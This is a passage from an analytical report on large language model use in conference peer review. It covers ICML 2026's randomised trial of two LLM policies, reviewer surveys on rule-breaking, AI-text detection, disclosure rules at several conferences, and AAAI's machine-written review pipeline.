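| Outcome | Papers kept under the permissive policy, compared with switched papers | Randomised reviewers of the same paper |
|---|---|---|
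| Acceptance rate | −0.5 points (−2.7 to 1.7) | Not applicable |
| Score (1–6) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.05) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.07) |
| Confidence (1–5) | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.07) |
| Length in characters | 250 (204 to 296) | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Rated quality | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.10) |

ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others, but the true difference could be a couple of percentage points in either direction. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. This comparison is more precise, and the ban probably changed the average score by no more than 0.05 points.

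Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy in the comparison of papers and about 5.5% longer in the comparison of reviewers, a difference of 30 or 40 words.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the mix of reviewers had hidden an effect. They grouped the 12,297 papers under the permissive policy that had exactly four reviewers with known policies by how many of the four could use LLMs. Outcomes were similar regardless of that number. ICML had not randomised it, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparisons, but a large effect would probably have produced a trend across the groups.

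### The small gain in rated quality

Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 standard deviations, for papers under the permissive policy. This gain did not appear when the researchers compared randomised reviewers of the same paper, but that comparison does not rule it out. Only 560 of the 940 papers had quality ratings for both groups, and the resulting interval of −0.11 to 0.10 includes 0.08. Alternatively, the gain may have come from the people who had asked to use LLMs, who could not review the switched papers and may write slightly better reviews whether or not they use an LLM.

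Length explains part of the gain, since the difference fell from 0.08 to 0.04 when Kim and colleagues adjusted for it. Longer reviews may contain more useful comments, but people also reward length for its own sake. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten NeurIPS 2022 reviews with repetition and filler, raising their average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly showed either the original or the padded version to 458 reviewers and area chairs who had not handled those papers. The padded reviews scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, and participants even rated them as better supported and more constructive.

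ICML's rating scale may have lowered ratings under the permissive policy. ICML told area chairs to give the lowest rating to a review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated", and such reviews were probably more common where reviewers could use LLMs. But LLMs may also have raised ratings by making reviews read better without making them more informative. It is unclear which effect was larger, so a difference of 0.08 is poor evidence that limited LLM use improves reviews.

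### How far reviewers followed their policy

The two policies might have led to similar results because reviewers ignored them. To check, Kim and colleagues ran samples of the reviews through Pangram, which labelled each one human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

| Reviews | Share that Pangram labelled human-written (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Of papers under the conservative policy | 52.2% (45.9–58.4%) |
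| Of papers under the permissive policy | 37.0% (31.3–42.7%) |
| By reviewers who asked for the conservative policy and got it | 59.0% (52.8–65.2%) |
| By reviewers who asked for the permissive policy and got it | 29.0% (20.1–37.9%) |
| By reviewers randomly assigned to the conservative policy | 48.2% (43.8–52.6%) |
| By reviewers randomly assigned to the permissive policy | 35.4% (31.2–39.6%) |

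The last two rows are the best evidence that the ban changed behaviour. These reviewers were assigned to a policy at random, and the gap of about 13 points is too large to be due to chance. Pangram's errors are unlikely to have created the gap, since they would affect both groups, and they probably made it look smaller. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labels about three quarters of carefully polished reviews as human-written, and polishing was one of the main things the permissive policy allowed. A reviewer who only asked an LLM to explain an equation would leave no trace in the text.

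The table also shows why the randomisation was necessary. Among reviewers who got the policy they had asked for, the gap was 30 points. If the ban affected them about as much as it affected the randomised reviewers, more than half of that gap came from differences between the people who chose each policy.

Many reviewers broke the ban. Pangram labelled more than half of the reviews in the randomised conservative group as AI-generated or mixed. Some of these reviewers may have used only a grammar checker, which the policy allowed. In Saha and colleagues' test with Grammarly, Pangram mislabelled 11% of reviews. Even if everyone who obeyed the ban had used a grammar checker and Pangram had mislabelled their reviews at that rate, about 46% of the group's reviews would still have involved an LLM. That estimate relies on Pangram's performance on reviews from before 2018, and people may write differently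 now. Still, violations were clearly far more common than the 1.5% of reviews that ICML caught with its hidden phrases.

### Permission to use an LLM and actual use

Reviewers were randomly assigned a policy to follow, but they still decided for themselves whether to use an LLM. The trial therefore measured the effect of the policies, which is what a conference choosing between them needs to know. The effect of LLM use itself could be much larger.

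If the ban stopped LLM use in 13 of every 100 reviews and left the other 87 unchanged, the average change in scores over all 100 would understate the effect on those 13 almost eightfold. Among randomised reviewers, the average difference in scores was probably no more than 0.07 points. That is compatible with a change of about half a point in each of the 13 reviews, which would matter on a scale where 3 is a weak reject and 4 a weak accept.

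The same calculation for the switched papers gives a limit closer to a quarter of a point, though that comparison also involved different kinds of reviewers. If the ban stopped many uses that Pangram cannot detect, as reviewers' survey answers suggest, the effect per review must be even smaller.

The results for the switched papers also cast some doubt on the earlier estimate from ICLR 2024. Pangram labelled 58.8% of the switched papers' reviews human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. Papers under the permissive policy therefore had about 0.8 more LLM-assisted reviews each. If each of these reviews raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, as estimated for ICLR 2024, the acceptance rate for these papers should have been about 2.6 points higher. It was slightly lower, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was 1.7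 points. The 2024 estimate also has a wide margin of error and concerns older models, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other.

The trial also offers little evidence about a conference where reviewers use no LLMs, because the ban did not produce one. And no one placed under the ban had strongly preferred to use an LLM. Reviewers with that preference made up a third of those ICML asked, and a conference-wide ban would affect them most. They might write worse reviews, break the rule or stop reviewing.

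NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to measure LLM use more directly. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without an LLM, to use one in OpenReview as they like, or to use it with structured guidance. It records their exchanges with the LLM, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked. But reviewers assigned to work without an LLM could still use an outside chatbot, and the experiment includes only reviewers and authors who agreed to take part.

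### Accuracy and fully delegated reviews

Equal acceptance rates do not mean that ICML accepted the same papers or made equally good decisions. For example, if 1,000 papers were reviewed once under each policy, area chairs could accept 265 (26.5%) both times but overlook serious errors in 20 of the accepted papers under one policy and in 60 under the other.

Reviewers' decisions vary widely even when the rules stay the same. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) reports that in studies at NeurIPS, the acceptance of 16–23% of papers depended on which group reviewed them. A policy could change which of these papers are accepted without changing the number accepted. To measure reviewers' accuracy, organisers would need to know which papers were sound. They could, for instance, plant errors in some papers and count how many the reviewers found.

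Neither policy allowed reviewers to have an LLM judge a paper or write the review, so the trial did not test the effect of permitting this. Other researchers have studied LLM-written reviews, with conflicting results. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared LLM-written reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had considered unusually good. The LLM reviews were better by every measure the two researchers could construct.

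Hamroun (2026) assessed LLM reviewers much less favorably in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*. He had four current LLMs review 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The LLMs recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, even though all the articles had passed peer review. The rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

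Those detection rates are not obviously worse than those of human reviewers, who can miss planted flaws too. The disagreement about recommendations is a bigger problem, because if reviewers delegated their judgement to models, a paper's chances of acceptance could depend heavily on which models they used.

### Are bans pointless, or is limited use harmless?

ICML rejected 497 papers to enforce a rule that made no visible difference to scores or decisions. Critics of bans could object to this with some reason if the rule is meant to change which papers get in. But ICML also wanted to respect authors who did not want anyone to feed their papers to an LLM, and those authors care whether reviewers complied. The ban reduced LLM use but did not come close to ending it, so the results are not evidence that a ban most reviewers obeyed would have no effect. The results also don't suggest that this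 ban did any harm, since reviewers who had agreed to work without an LLM were just as confident and gave much the same scores.

The trial provides some evidence that limited LLM use is harmless, because average scores did not change even though some reviewers under the permissive policy went beyond what it allowed. It is not proof, because the comparison group used LLMs too, and the trial did not measure whether the reviews were accurate or whether reviewers of the same paper began to make the same points. If two reviewers repeated the same mistaken objection from an LLM, their average score could still look normal.

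Organisers choosing between ICML's two policies would do better to base the decision on factors such as confidentiality, authors' wishes and the burden of enforcement. The trial gives little reason to expect the choice to change the acceptance rate by more than about three percentage points at a similar conference with similar compliance.

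## What reviewers admit to and what researchers want

Pangram's labels suggested that about half of the reviews under ICML's ban involved an LLM. In July 2026, two months after the conference announced its decisions, the organisers asked reviewers about their LLM use in an anonymous survey. More than a fifth of those under the conservative policy admitted using an LLM, and more than a third of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it forbade. Most respondents wanted future rules to allow some help from LLMs, but many doubted that anyone could enforce the limits.

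### Who answered

Kim and colleagues received 1,486 valid responses from 1,311 reviewers, 160 area chairs and 19 senior area chairs. A few respondents held two roles. About 7% of ICML's reviewers took part. PhD students (37%) and faculty members (33%) were the largest groups, and 72% of the reviewers had also submitted papers.

The sample probably understates rule-breaking. ICML excluded the people it had already caught using an LLM against the rules. Conscientious reviewers were also more likely to answer. Gold awards for reviewing went to 25% of all reviewers, but 41% of respondents had one. Weighting the answers to correct for this hardly changed the rates of rule-breaking, which came to 23.3% under the conservative policy and 35.9% under the permissive one. But respondents may also differ from other reviewers in ways that the awards don't capture. For example, reviewers who had pasted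 in every review from a chatbot had little reason to complete a nine-minute survey about it, even an anonymous one.

Some respondents may also have concealed which policy they were under. When asked, 124 reviewers said they were unsure and 30 skipped the question. Kim and colleagues suggest that some had forgotten and others were reluctant to say. Of the 662 reviewers who reported using an LLM, 165 placed themselves under the conservative policy and about 389 under the permissive one. The remaining 108 or so were among the 154 who named neither policy. About 70% of that group therefore reported using an LLM, compared with half of all the reviewers in the survey. Many of these 108 may have been under the permissive policy, but if all of them had been under the conservative one, the share of its reviewers admitting LLM use would rise from 22.5% to about a third.

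### What reviewers admitted

When Agarwal and colleagues designed the two policies, they expected violations to be "non-negligible, but not rampant". Under the conservative policy, 165 of 732 reviewers (22.5%) reported using an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers used an LLM, and 155 of 425 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited.

The table shows what reviewers under the permissive policy did beyond the uses it allowed.

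| Use of an LLM | Status under the permissive policy | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Check technical correctness | Not mentioned | 40.7% |
| Brainstorm feedback, questions or edge cases | Forbidden | 24.2% |
| Expand notes into full text | Not mentioned | 22.8% |
| Draft an outline or parts of the review | Forbidden | 16.2% |
| Understand, evaluate or respond to the authors' reply | Not mentioned | 15.3% |
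| Identify strengths or weaknesses | Forbidden | 14.8% |
| Combine the views of several reviews | Not mentioned | 4.5% |

The 36.5% figure covers both slight and serious violations. A reviewer who asked an LLM for missed edge cases after finishing a review counts the same as one who had it outline the whole text. About one in six let an LLM draft at least an outline or part of the review, which the organisers had particularly wanted to prevent. The total also depends on ICML's rule, which did not forbid checking correctness with an LLM. Two in five reviewers did this, so the violation rate would have been above 40% if ICML had forbidden it.

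Among all reviewers who used an LLM, the most common uses were polishing their own text (73.8%), understanding the paper (66.5%) and reviewing related work (37.5%). The conservative policy prohibited all three uses and the permissive policy allowed them, so many of the reviewers who broke the ban probably did only what the permissive policy allowed.

It is less clear whether reviewers kept the papers confidential. Where respondents specified their account type, 59% of the tools they named were standard versions, 16% came through an employer or university, and 7% were free. An ordinary consumer subscription met ICML's privacy condition only if the user had opted out of training, and the survey had no question about opting out.

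Nearly half of the area chairs (75 of 160) also used an LLM, mostly to polish their writing or to combine the reviews into a meta-review. About one in six of those who described their use had asked an LLM to help them understand papers. None of this broke a specific rule, because ICML had not set any for area chairs' use of LLMs.

### The reasons they gave

The survey asked people who had used an LLM for reviewing whether any of their use, at ICML or elsewhere, might have been inappropriate, and 527 reviewers answered. Those who thought so commonly blamed an excessive workload, time pressure or uncertainty about what help was acceptable. Some felt they no longer fully owned their reviews, and one admitted having been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Kim and colleagues do not report how many people gave each reason.

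Uncertainty is a reasonable excuse under the permissive policy, which did not mention several common uses, but a poor one under a ban.

Workload is a more plausible reason for breaking ICML's ban. Bogner and Verdecchia (2026), in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 120 reviewers in a neighbouring field, and 110 of them named a high workload and competing priorities as an obstacle to writing better reviews. But the ICML reviewers who followed the ban were presumably busy too, so workload cannot be the whole explanation.

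### Three measures of rule-breaking

Kim and colleagues' study contains three very different measures of how often reviewers broke the conservative policy.

| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | People who admit using an LLM | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram | Reviews labelled AI-generated or mixed | About 48% of sampled reviews |

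The survey counts reviewers, while the other two methods count reviews. If 100 reviewers write five reviews each, and 40 of them use an LLM for one review, then 40% of the reviewers have broken the ban, but only 8% of the reviews (40 of 500) involve an LLM. When everyone writes the same number of reviews, the share of reviewers who break the ban is always at least as high as the share of reviews that involve an LLM.

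This explains part of the gap between the hidden-phrase and survey results. The phrases caught between 4% and 5% of the reviewers under the ban when counted by person, still far below 22.5%.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how people used LLMs. The phrases did not catch reviewers who pasted only their own review into a chatbot for polishing, because the chatbot never received the instruction. They also did not catch reviewers who asked an LLM to explain a proof and then wrote the review alone.

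Counting reviewers instead of reviews makes the gap between the survey and Pangram harder to explain. If LLMs contributed to 48% of the reviews, at least about 48% of the reviewers must have used one, more than twice as many as admitted it. Adding back the people whom ICML excluded from the survey would raise the survey's figure only to about 26%.

Pangram's figure may be too high because reviewers could use grammar checkers. But even if everyone who obeyed the ban had used one, and Pangram had erred as often as in Saha and colleagues' test, the true share would be about 41%, or 34% at the lower end of the sampling error, still well above 26%. Pangram also misses some LLM use, so the true share could be higher than 48%.

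The survey's figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Few people would falsely admit to breaking a rule, but some who broke it would deny it or not answer. Others may not count a translation service or writing assistant as an LLM. The three measures together suggest that at least a quarter of the reviewers under the ban used an LLM, and perhaps half or more.

### Reported benefits

Most reviewers who used LLMs thought the tools had helped. About 76% reported spending less time on reviewing, while 12.5% reported that it took longer. Reviewing took less effort for 67%, and 57% felt more confident in their evaluations. When asked about quality, 76% thought their reviews had improved and only 3.4% thought they had become worse. Area chairs gave similar answers about their meta-reviews.

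One such benefit, according to the reviewer xz-liu, is help in checking whether a paper that claims to beat several earlier methods compares them fairly. The details are often scattered across appendices and the cited papers, and xz-liu thinks most reviewers skim them when tired. xz-liu says an LLM repeatedly helped find unfair comparisons that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

In the trial, area chairs saw little or no difference in review quality between the two policies. This gives some reason to doubt that reviews improved as much as reviewers believed, although the trial did not measure the effect of LLM use itself. Kim and colleagues also cite research showing that people overestimate the benefits of AI, and an earlier computer science study that found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews.

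About 84% of reviewers who used an LLM said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, but when asked whether they stood behind the claims in their reviews, about 17% expressed hesitation about at least a small number of them. Reviewers who had worked without an LLM did not get this question, so it is unclear whether LLMs caused the doubts.

### Why others did without

Half of the reviewers in the survey had not used an LLM, and 609 of them explained why. Area chairs gave similar reasons but in different proportions.

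| Reason for not using an LLM | Reviewers | Area chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, or uncertainty about them | 61.7% | 30.5% |
| Independent judgement and responsibility | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Distrust of LLMs' abilities | 21.5% | 23.2% |
| No need for one | 12.2% | 30.5% |
| Reviewing is a job for people | 11.8% | 22.0% |

Reviewers could give more than one reason. In the first row, about 375 reviewers said they abstained at least partly because of the policy, which is good evidence that rules affect behaviour even when conferences catch few violations.

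Some of the other reasons might not apply to better models. One reviewer called LLMs' critiques "shallow, unfair", but King and Worthington's comparison with expert reviews contradicts this. That result would not persuade someone who believes authors deserve a reader from their own field. One reviewer with this view expected colleagues to read the reviewer's papers and form their own opinions, and thought it only fair to do the same for them. A few people also worried that authors would start writing papers to please LLMs.

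### What the rules should allow

Kim and colleagues asked respondents which uses of LLMs they would permit if every reviewer obeyed the rules. Respondents broadly supported polishing text, understanding a paper and reviewing related work, which the permissive policy already allowed. Far fewer supported drafting a review, identifying strengths and weaknesses, or assessing originality and significance. Area chairs were less willing than reviewers to allow LLMs for understanding papers or checking their correctness, even though they depend on reviewers to find errors.

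Under these ideal conditions, at most 6.7% of any group (reviewers who had used an LLM, reviewers who had not, and area chairs) wanted a total ban. Yet authors had required the conservative policy for 29.4% of main-track papers, and 16.2% of reviewers had preferred it. The assumption of perfect obedience probably explains some of this difference. An author might be happy for a reviewer to polish a review with an LLM but still choose a ban because nobody can guarantee that the reviewer will use it only for that.

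When the survey dropped that assumption, 723 people described the policy they would prefer. Of these, 315 said their preference stayed the same, 29 said it changed, and the rest did not make this clear. Many respondents thought any rule would be extremely hard to enforce.

Of the few who changed their minds, some now wanted a complete ban, because allowing one use would tempt reviewers to let the LLM do everything. Others wanted to permit broad use, because unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

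The survey provides some support for both arguments. About 40% of the reviewers who used an LLM under the permissive policy went beyond what it explicitly allowed. Some reviewers also broke the ban, and ICML caught fewer than one in five of them. Reviewers who obeyed the ban gave up help that most users say saves time, while most of those who broke it went unpunished.

The choice between a ban and broad permission depends partly on which failure a conference considers worse. A ban reduces the number of reviewers who use an LLM, which matters to authors who do not want their papers entered into one. Broad permission is fairer to honest reviewers but does not address those authors' concern.

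Respondents were also divided about letting LLMs write whole reviews. When asked whether ICML should test clearly labelled machine-written reviews alongside human ones, 53.9% supported some form of test, with 31.7% wanting the reviews only for authors who asked for them and 22.2% wanting them for every paper. Another 29.9% were opposed, and 16.1% were unsure.

### Other surveys of researchers

Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, analysed a larger survey from a year earlier, with answers from 2,385 people who had taken part in ICLR 2025, mostly as authors and reviewers. Two of the researchers, Vishisht Rao and Nihar Shah, had also helped to develop the method of hidden phrases. When respondents were asked whether conferences should provide LLM-generated reviews to supplement human ones, 56.0% said no and 44.0% said yes.

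The ICML survey covered only a test, and its most popular option left the choice to authors. Someone could support a voluntary trial and still oppose machine-written reviews as a regular service, so the survey does not show that opinion has shifted in favour of them.

Rao, Payan and colleagues mainly asked about open reviewing, in which a conference publishes its reviews and sometimes its rejected papers. About 39% of respondents thought this deters reviewers from submitting entirely machine-written reviews, and 11% thought it encourages them. They also report that 71.9% believed publishing rejected papers with the authors' names could deter low-quality AI-generated submissions. They added that question after the survey had begun, and 648 people answered it. Respondents could tick a statement denying the deterrent effect but none affirming it, so the figure seems to include everyone who did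 not tick the denial.

Only 27.1% of respondents supported publishing all rejected papers. The main concern was that later reviewers would hold an earlier rejection against a paper.

Outside computer science, LLM use in reviewing was common by mid-2025. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers that May and June and reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. Another Frontiers article, *AI in peer review* (2025), makes the weaker claim that the same 53% had "tried" AI during peer review, and adds that only about 19% used it to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument.

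NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) lists writing the report as reviewers' most common use of AI (59%), followed by summarising findings (29%) and flagging misconduct (28%). The 59% must be a share of AI users, since it exceeds the share of all reviewers who had used AI. Use ranged from 31% in North America to 77% in China. A worldwide conference that bans LLMs may therefore be asking much more of reviewers in some countries than in others. Frontiers favours wider use of AI in publishing, so it had an interest in showing that most reviewers have already adopted it.

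Researchers may be more comfortable using AI on other people's papers than having others use it on theirs. *How is AI used in peer review?* (Feetham-Walker, 2025) reports a survey of 348 researchers by the physics publisher IOP Publishing. A third used AI tools to help them review, but most would be uncomfortable if a reviewer used AI to assess their own work. 41% expected AI to have a positive effect on peer review, up from 29% in 2024, although IOP Publishing warns that the two samples differed in size and population.

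Authors at ICML seemed more relaxed, since most allowed the permissive policy, but some may have done so only because they wanted to use an LLM for their own reviews.

The software engineers in Bogner and Verdecchia's survey were more sympathetic to a total ban than ICML's respondents. Of the 120 engineers, 41 (34%) wanted to forbid LLMs in reviewing completely and 62 (52%) did not. They were not asked to assume that everyone would obey the ban. Banning authors and reviewers who use LLMs unethically had much broader support, with 81 in favour and 17 against.

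The word "unethically" makes that proposal easy to support, because each respondent could imagine a different offence. Bogner and Verdecchia acknowledge that the definition needs work, but they read the result as a sign that people are tired of offenders going unpunished. They contrast it with ICSE 2026, a leading software engineering conference, which let authors correct invented references in accepted papers without penalty.

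### Reviewers who decline machine-written papers

Some reviewers have set their own rule instead of waiting for conferences to act. Jessica Hullman, who proposed the model of three types of author, and Auyon Siddiq of the University of California, Los Angeles, maintain a public pledge called the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (2026). People who adopt it decline to review a paper if its prose appears to be predominantly AI-generated. The pledge includes a two-sentence reply that they can send to the editor.

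Reviewers normally assume that authors chose each claim deliberately and are prepared to defend it, but Hullman and Siddiq argue that heavily machine-written prose gives reviewers less reason to do so. Because reviewing is voluntary and expert attention is scarce, the two consider reviewers entitled to spend it on papers where the authors' involvement is clearer. They hope that refusals to review will push journals and conferences to check that authors stand behind their papers before sending them out.

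The pledge explicitly does not treat AI-written prose as a perfect sign of absent authors, oppose all use of AI in scientific writing, or recommend accepting or rejecting papers on this evidence alone. It sets no standard of proof and requires only that reviewers have reasonable grounds and know the weaknesses of their evidence. It does not excuse reviewers who break confidentiality by uploading a manuscript to a detection service. Hullman and Siddiq do not see detection as a long-term solution.

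Refusing to review a paper is easier to defend than rejecting it, because another reviewer can still take it. But without a detector that keeps the manuscript confidential, reviewers have to judge for themselves whether the prose is machine-written, and they may turn away authors who used an LLM only to translate their work. The pledge also suits journals better than conferences with reciprocal reviewing, where authors who refuse an assigned paper may be neglecting a duty that their own submission depends on.

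The pledge lists its two maintainers but no signatories, so it is unclear how many reviewers follow it. If many did, heavily machine-written papers would increasingly go to the reviewers who object least to such prose, who may also be the most likely to let an LLM write their reviews.

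## Alternatives to a ban: disclosure, conference-run AI tools and submission limits

For their 2027 editions, several conferences relied less on bans. FAccT dropped its ban on generated text, and STOC let both authors and reviewers use LLMs. AISTATS, which had the most complete ban for reviewers in 2026, decided to have an AI system review every submission.

Disclosure rules are meant to show how authors and reviewers used AI. A conference that runs its own AI tool can control what happens to confidential papers and test the tool before relying on it. Submission limits are meant to save reviewers' time, which neither a ban nor a disclosure rule does directly.

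### Allowing LLMs if people disclose them

In October 2026, FAccT announced a new rule that allows authors to use generative AI to create content if they disclose this appropriately and remain fully responsible for the work (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Authors must disclose all substantive uses, including generating ideas.

The chairs described the change as bringing FAccT closer to ACM's authorship policy. But ACM had stopped requiring authors to disclose help with writing five months earlier, so FAccT's new rule resembles ACM's old policy more than its current one.

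STOC went further and covered reviewers too. Its program committee of 99 researchers voted to adopt the rules after what STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* calls "intense debates". Everyone may use LLMs but should fully disclose how they use them. STOC suggests that authors add a paragraph on "AI methodology" to every paper, even if only to state that they used no AI. Each review has a section on how the reviewer used AI. Reviewers must still evaluate the paper themselves, but STOC explicitly lets them use an LLM to check whether a result is correct, a use that ICML's permissive policy did not mention.

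AISTATS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 also allows authors to use AI for research and writing, and requires an AI use statement in every submission. The chairs may reject papers whose writing is "unclear, unfocused, or padded", which the call describes as typical of insufficiently edited AI-generated text. Chairs can judge this by reading the paper, without a detector. The rule doesn't penalize authors who use an LLM to write clearly, though it also misses careless papers written in smooth prose.

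Researchers disagree about whether compulsory disclosure is worth the effort. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that conferences and journals in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed disclosures, and that researchers should treat them as a serious part of their work, not an extra chore. The essay begins with a disclosure that Kretschmer used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text without it.

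A specific disclosure can help a reviewer. If a paper states that an LLM found the argument for the fourth lemma of a long proof and that the authors checked the rest more thoroughly, the reviewer knows to start with that lemma. A sentence such as "we used AI tools to assist with this work" tells the reviewer almost nothing.

Turner (2026), in *I’m Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues that disclosure doesn't make a paper's conclusions any easier to check. Editors and reviewers still have to examine the evidence and references, and people, like LLMs, choose wrong parameters and cite the wrong papers. Turner also considers enforcement impossible, because a detector may identify generated prose but not an argument that someone got from an LLM and wrote up alone. Authors who follow the rule have to explain themselves and may make reviewers suspicious, while dishonest authors can leave the box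 unchecked. Turner nevertheless requires disclosures from students, and finds this awkward.

These objections are strongest when a conference has nothing to check a disclosure statement against. ICLR's 2027 rule for reviewers is better in this respect because anyone who polishes a review with an LLM must also submit the original text. ICLR reserves the right to use these originals and AI detectors, and the penalties for misrepresentation can include rejecting all of a reviewer's papers or restricting their future submissions. STOC requires much less paperwork but depends more on people's honesty. It suggests that even authors who used no AI include a statement, which may make disclosures of AI use less conspicuous.

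### Making submissions public

ICML's permissive policy allowed only private tools, to keep papers confidential, but the organisers could not enforce this condition. STOC doesn't need it because all submitted papers are posted publicly, and authors must explicitly consent to this when they submit. A reviewer can therefore use an ordinary chatbot account to polish a paragraph about a paper's main idea without revealing a secret.

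This doesn't answer the other objection to LLMs in reviewing, that a reviewer may adopt the model's opinion instead of forming one. STOC only tells reviewers not to let LLMs replace their judgement. Authors also can't insist that nobody use an LLM on their paper, though they could at ICML, so those who object have to submit to another conference.

Authors also give up their anonymity. STOC gives three reasons: authors should be willing to stand behind their work, the committee can more easily find reviewers without conflicts of interest, and the other new rules would be hard to combine with anonymity. But reviewers may trust a famous name and look for faults in a paper by an unknown student. This risk may be greater when the committee suspects that many unfamiliar authors have submitted proofs they don't understand.

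Public submission also exposes rejections, because anyone can compare the list of submissions with the final programme. Rao, Payan and colleagues surveyed ICLR participants, and only a minority wanted all rejections to be public. STOC sees an advantage, however, because it expects authors to submit complete papers instead of drafts rushed to meet the deadline if everyone can read them.

### AI tools run by conferences

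Conference organisers who want to keep submissions confidential can provide an AI tool themselves. This lets them negotiate how the AI company handles the papers, give everyone the same model and keep records of its output. Organisers have used such tools at almost every stage of reviewing.

| Conference | What the tool provides | Who sees it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| STOC 2026 | Comments on a draft paper | Authors who ask for them, before submission |
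| ICLR 2025 | Comments on a review | The reviewer, after writing the review |
| AAAI 2026 | A review without scores | Authors, reviewers and chairs, along with the human reviews |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Help through a chat interface | Participating reviewers, while reviewing |
| EMNLP 2026 | A review | Authors only, after they have replied to the human reviews |
| AISTATS 2027 | A review of factual correctness | Authors before they reply, then reviewers and area chairs |

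Error-prone tools are safest to use before submission. STOC's experimental program offered authors comments from a version of Google's Gemini adapted for mathematical rigour, so that they could correct technical mistakes before the deadline. The program was optional, and Woodruff promised in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the committee would not see the comments, so a mistaken objection to a step in a proof might waste an author's time but would not lead to a rejection.

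ICLR 2025 used an LLM to improve reviews instead of papers. According to Baumann and colleagues, the trial covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. Revising a review does not necessarily make it more accurate. The tool commented on finished reviews, so reviewers had already formed an opinion before they saw its feedback.

### What AAAI learned from 22,977 machine-written reviews

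AAAI was the first major conference to give LLM-written reviews to all the papers in full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* how they produced one for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. Each review was clearly labeled, contained no score or recommendation, and supplemented the human reviews.

The team used OpenAI's GPT-5, the company's most capable model available to them at the time. Asking an LLM for a whole review in one prompt tends to give poor results, so they divided the work into steps:

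1. A program converted the PDF into text, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF.
2. The model examined five aspects of the paper in turn: its story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and experiments, and search the web for related work.
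3. The model combined its findings into a draft review.
4. It compared the draft with the paper, looking for unsupported claims and other mistakes, and then wrote a corrected version.
5. Another model checked the reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities, and people inspected the ones it flagged.

The cost was less than a dollar per paper, or under $23,000 in total. OpenAI, a conference sponsor, covered it by donating credits. Under its agreement with AAAI, the company kept no record of the papers or reviews.

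The team found no invented references in a random sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, although one citation named the wrong venue.

The team surveyed authors and committee members on whether the reviews were useful and received 5,834 responses, each about a particular review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine measures of quality. Their largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, where they averaged 0.67 points higher. They also scored 0.61 higher for raising new points and 0.48 higher for thoroughness.

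Respondents preferred human reviews on the other three measures. They thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more, made more technical errors, and offered slightly more wrong or unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors judge all reviews more harshly, the combined averages make human reviewers look worse than they were. When Biswas and colleagues compared the groups separately, authors favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. This isn't surprising, since a human reviewer could recommend rejection and the AI system could not.

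Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But only 13.8% of committee members said an AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The reviews seem to have helped authors revise their papers more than they helped the conference choose papers.

The team also tested whether the system could find known errors. They had an LLM plant errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered versions. They then compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

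| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All types | 43% | 64% |

Dividing the task into steps clearly helped. The system was weakest on significance, which matches the complaints in the survey. Part of this weakness came from how the system combined its findings. The step that examined significance caught 53% of the errors in significance, but some of those never reached the final review.

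The test counted the errors that the system found but not its false complaints, so a reviewer who objected to everything would score well. An LLM planted the errors, which may make them easier for another LLM to find than researchers' real mistakes. No human reviewers took the same test, so the 64% result doesn't show whether the system was better or worse than they would have been.

### The case against machine-written reviews

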